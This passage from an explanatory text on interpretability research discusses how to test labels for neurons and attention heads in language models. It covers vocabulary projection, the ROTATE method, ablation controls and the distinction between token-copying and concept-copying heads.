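Here Kurt is the kurtosis minus 3. The first term rewards extreme scores for a few tokens. The rest of the formula keeps v close to w, so the search doesn't end at a concept unrelated to the neuron. λ sets the balance between these two aims. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. In one Gemma-2 2B neuron, it found separate directions for "until" and for "negative".

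Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each direction from its top 50 tokens and from texts that matched it. The language model then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that did not. They counted a direction as faithful if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For comparison, they also split the neurons using features from sparse autoencoders:

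| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best sparse autoencoder result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did better than the alternatives everywhere, but more than half of its directions in Gemma failed the test. The scores also apply to the weights that determine when a neuron is active, not the vector it writes. Avrahamy and colleagues fed the written vector back into the model and had the model describe it. Removing one direction made that direction's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the descriptions, while removing a different direction made them slightly more frequent.

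A simpler approach is to read the top 50 tokens of w·U, mask them, read the next 50, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of the resulting descriptions were faithful. When a language model had to choose which of five descriptions explained why a neuron was active, it was right 4% of the time with this approach and 55% to 60% of the time with ROTATE. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Reading further down the list fails because adding concepts changes the order of the tokens. Suppose one part of a vector gives "ride" a score of 5, "school" −2 and "and" 3, while another gives "ride" −2, "school" 5 and "and" 3. The sum gives "and" 6 and the other two words 3 each, so "and" ranks first although neither part favours it most. In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the top tokens in ROTATE's directions were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list. Their median rank was 122,302 out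 of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens.

A search that reaches so far down the token list could easily find themes that the neuron doesn't use, so the test on newly written examples is essential. Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single directions and found that the neuron mostly stopped responding to texts matched to the removed direction. This is weaker evidence because they had matched each text to the direction it aligned with most, and we would expect removing that direction to have the largest effect.

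ROTATE was tested on neurons, not attention heads. Since a head can write in many directions, adapting it to heads would require deciding which vectors to rotate. The adapted method would still miss functions such as position, since it only searches for directions that correspond to tokens.

### Testing a label on unseen tokens

The obvious explanation for a head's theme can be wrong even when the theme itself is right. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends mostly between the names of places, along with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. This is evidence against the natural explanation that the head connects things that belong together.

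This led to a new hypothesis, which they tested on 185 sentences they had generated. Each sentence listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, so the head was picking out what did not belong.

The same approach works for promoted tokens as for attention. In the Paris example, the analyst would write down the predicted capitals before computing any new rows. The best test cases are countries whose capital is not their best-known city, such as Australia. If a head that encodes no information about capitals ranked the capital above the best-known city half the time, the probability of it doing so for at least nine out of ten countries would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. It may be hard to find ten such countries where both cities are single tokens.

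Testing new inputs can also show where a correct label stops applying. In the line-width head, the examples suggested that the head's behaviour on years applied to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A label can pass such a test without covering everything the head does. After establishing that the place-name head picks out the odd one out, Luger and colleagues looked again at its behavior on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained only places from the same region. They concluded that they had found one mechanism within the head, not a full description of it.

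### Testing whether the model needs the head

Correct predictions about a head's scores don't show that the model relies on those scores. Ablation can test this if the control tasks match the competing explanations. For the Paris example, the analyst could remove the head and test the model on capitals, on the languages of the same countries, and on repeating names from the text. If performance drops only on capitals, this supports the capital explanation. If it drops equally on capitals and languages, a topic association is more likely. If the model can no longer repeat names, the head probably copies. Elhelo and Geva ran this kind of test on a group of heads when they removed Pythia's capital heads, which left performance on control tasks intact.

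If removing the head has no effect, the label may still be correct. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They therefore blocked many groups of heads and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. An analyst could do the same for heads with similar token lists, since these are the most likely to compensate for one another.

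### The same output from different attention rules

Two heads can have similar token lists but different functions, most clearly when they share an output rule but differ in where they attend. M can't show this difference.

An ordinary induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Luger and colleagues found heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that need only a loose match between the current token and the earlier one. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Other heads matched words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or "aunt" with "uncle".

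To find out what the poetry head was matching, they split the vectors at both positions into features from a separately trained network. If x_i is approximately Σ_a c_a·f_a and x_j is approximately Σ_b c_b·f_b, where each f is a feature's direction and each c is its strength, then apart from the scaling factor the attention score is

x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ ≈ Σ_a Σ_b c_a · c_b · (f_a · W_QK · f_bᵀ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For "gleam" and the line break, the largest contribution came from a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, paired with one for a line break after a similar sound. Splitting the head's output in the same way showed that its main effect was to turn a line break into a prediction of a line break, exactly as in literal copying. The "fuzzy" part of the match was entirely in the QK matrix. An analyst comparing only token lists would reasonably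 have called both heads copiers and missed that one of them matches rhymes.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of copying head that the model uses for different purposes. Token copiers copy one token at a time, while concept copiers transfer a whole word or name, even one made of several tokens. Suppose a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Token copiers attend to "window", the next token to write, and concept copiers attend to "ane", where the model has already combined the pieces.

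The researchers found both kinds by transferring a head's output from one run to another. In the first run, the prompt contained a sequence of random tokens followed by a word, and then the same sequence again, so the model could expect the word to follow. In the second run, they replaced the first sequence and the word with other tokens. They then inserted one head's output from the first run, taken just before the word should start. The concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of the word's second token:

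(1 / |C|) · Σ_c [P(c₂ with the inserted output) − P(c₂ without it)]

Here C is the set of words and c₂ is the second token of word c. A head that helps predict the second token before the model has reached the first may be carrying information about the whole word. The token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the head's effect on the first of them. In Llama-2 7B, few heads ranked among the highest on both measures.

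To test what the model uses them for, Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages and had the model complete lists of words:

| Task | Without token copiers | Without concept copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense | Fails | Little affected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little affected | Gets worse |
| Copy English words | Little affected | Little affected |

The last row shows how the choice of task can hide a difference between the two kinds of head. Both can copy English words, so an analyst who tested only that would see no damage from removing either kind and might conclude that they are interchangeable, or that neither matters. Without 32 of its token copiers, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have copied word for word.

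The two kinds of head also differ in what they write. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept copiers while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to give the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had transferred a meaning that wasn't tied to one language. The study measured effects on predictions and didn't compare token lists, so it doesn't show how closely the two kinds of head would match under vocabulary projection.

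The division isn't absolute. Some heads in Llama-2 7B attend to both the next token and the end of the word, and removing token copiers gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B. Researchers have also made the opposite mistake, giving different names to the same copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small because they had found it in different tasks.

### Attention analysis

To compare two heads' attention, an analyst should use texts where the proposed rules predict different attention patterns. A rhyming poem without repeated words would distinguish a literal induction head from one that matches rhymes, but repeated English sentences wouldn't. To distinguish token copiers from concept copiers, the texts should contain words made of several tokens, because when a word is a single token, the next token is also the end of the word.

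Knowing which token a head attends to may still not be enough to identify its function. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues' place-name head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains some of the attention but probably not all of it.

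This also affects lists computed from weights, because the row of M for "a" would contain no information about Zambia. If a head often attends to words like "a" or to punctuation, the analyst should project its actual output as well.

### Why analysts still use token lists

Token lists take little compute to produce. Once an analyst has stored the two narrow matrices for a head in GPT-2 Small, computing one row of M takes about 3.2 million multiplications and requires no input text. The analyst can therefore screen every head in a model before using slower methods on the few that look interesting.

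They also cover inputs that a sample of text might miss. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most, because these are rare in ordinary text. M has a row for every token, however rare, but it doesn't cover every context in which a token might occur.

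Results from Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that this coverage is useful. The researchers combined ROTATE's descriptions of a neuron's directions and compared the combined description with ones based on the texts that activated the neuron most. On texts that activated the neuron less strongly, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons judged by a language model. Their advantage was smaller on the texts that activated it most strongly, where one of the example-based methods nearly tied with ROTATE. ROTATE's descriptions also drew on example texts, so this isn't a test of token lists alone.

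The best argument for token lists is that they have predicted the effects of changing the model, as in Elhelo and Geva's ablations. Elhelo and Geva chose the relations and word pairs in advance, so they could not adjust the label to fit the list.
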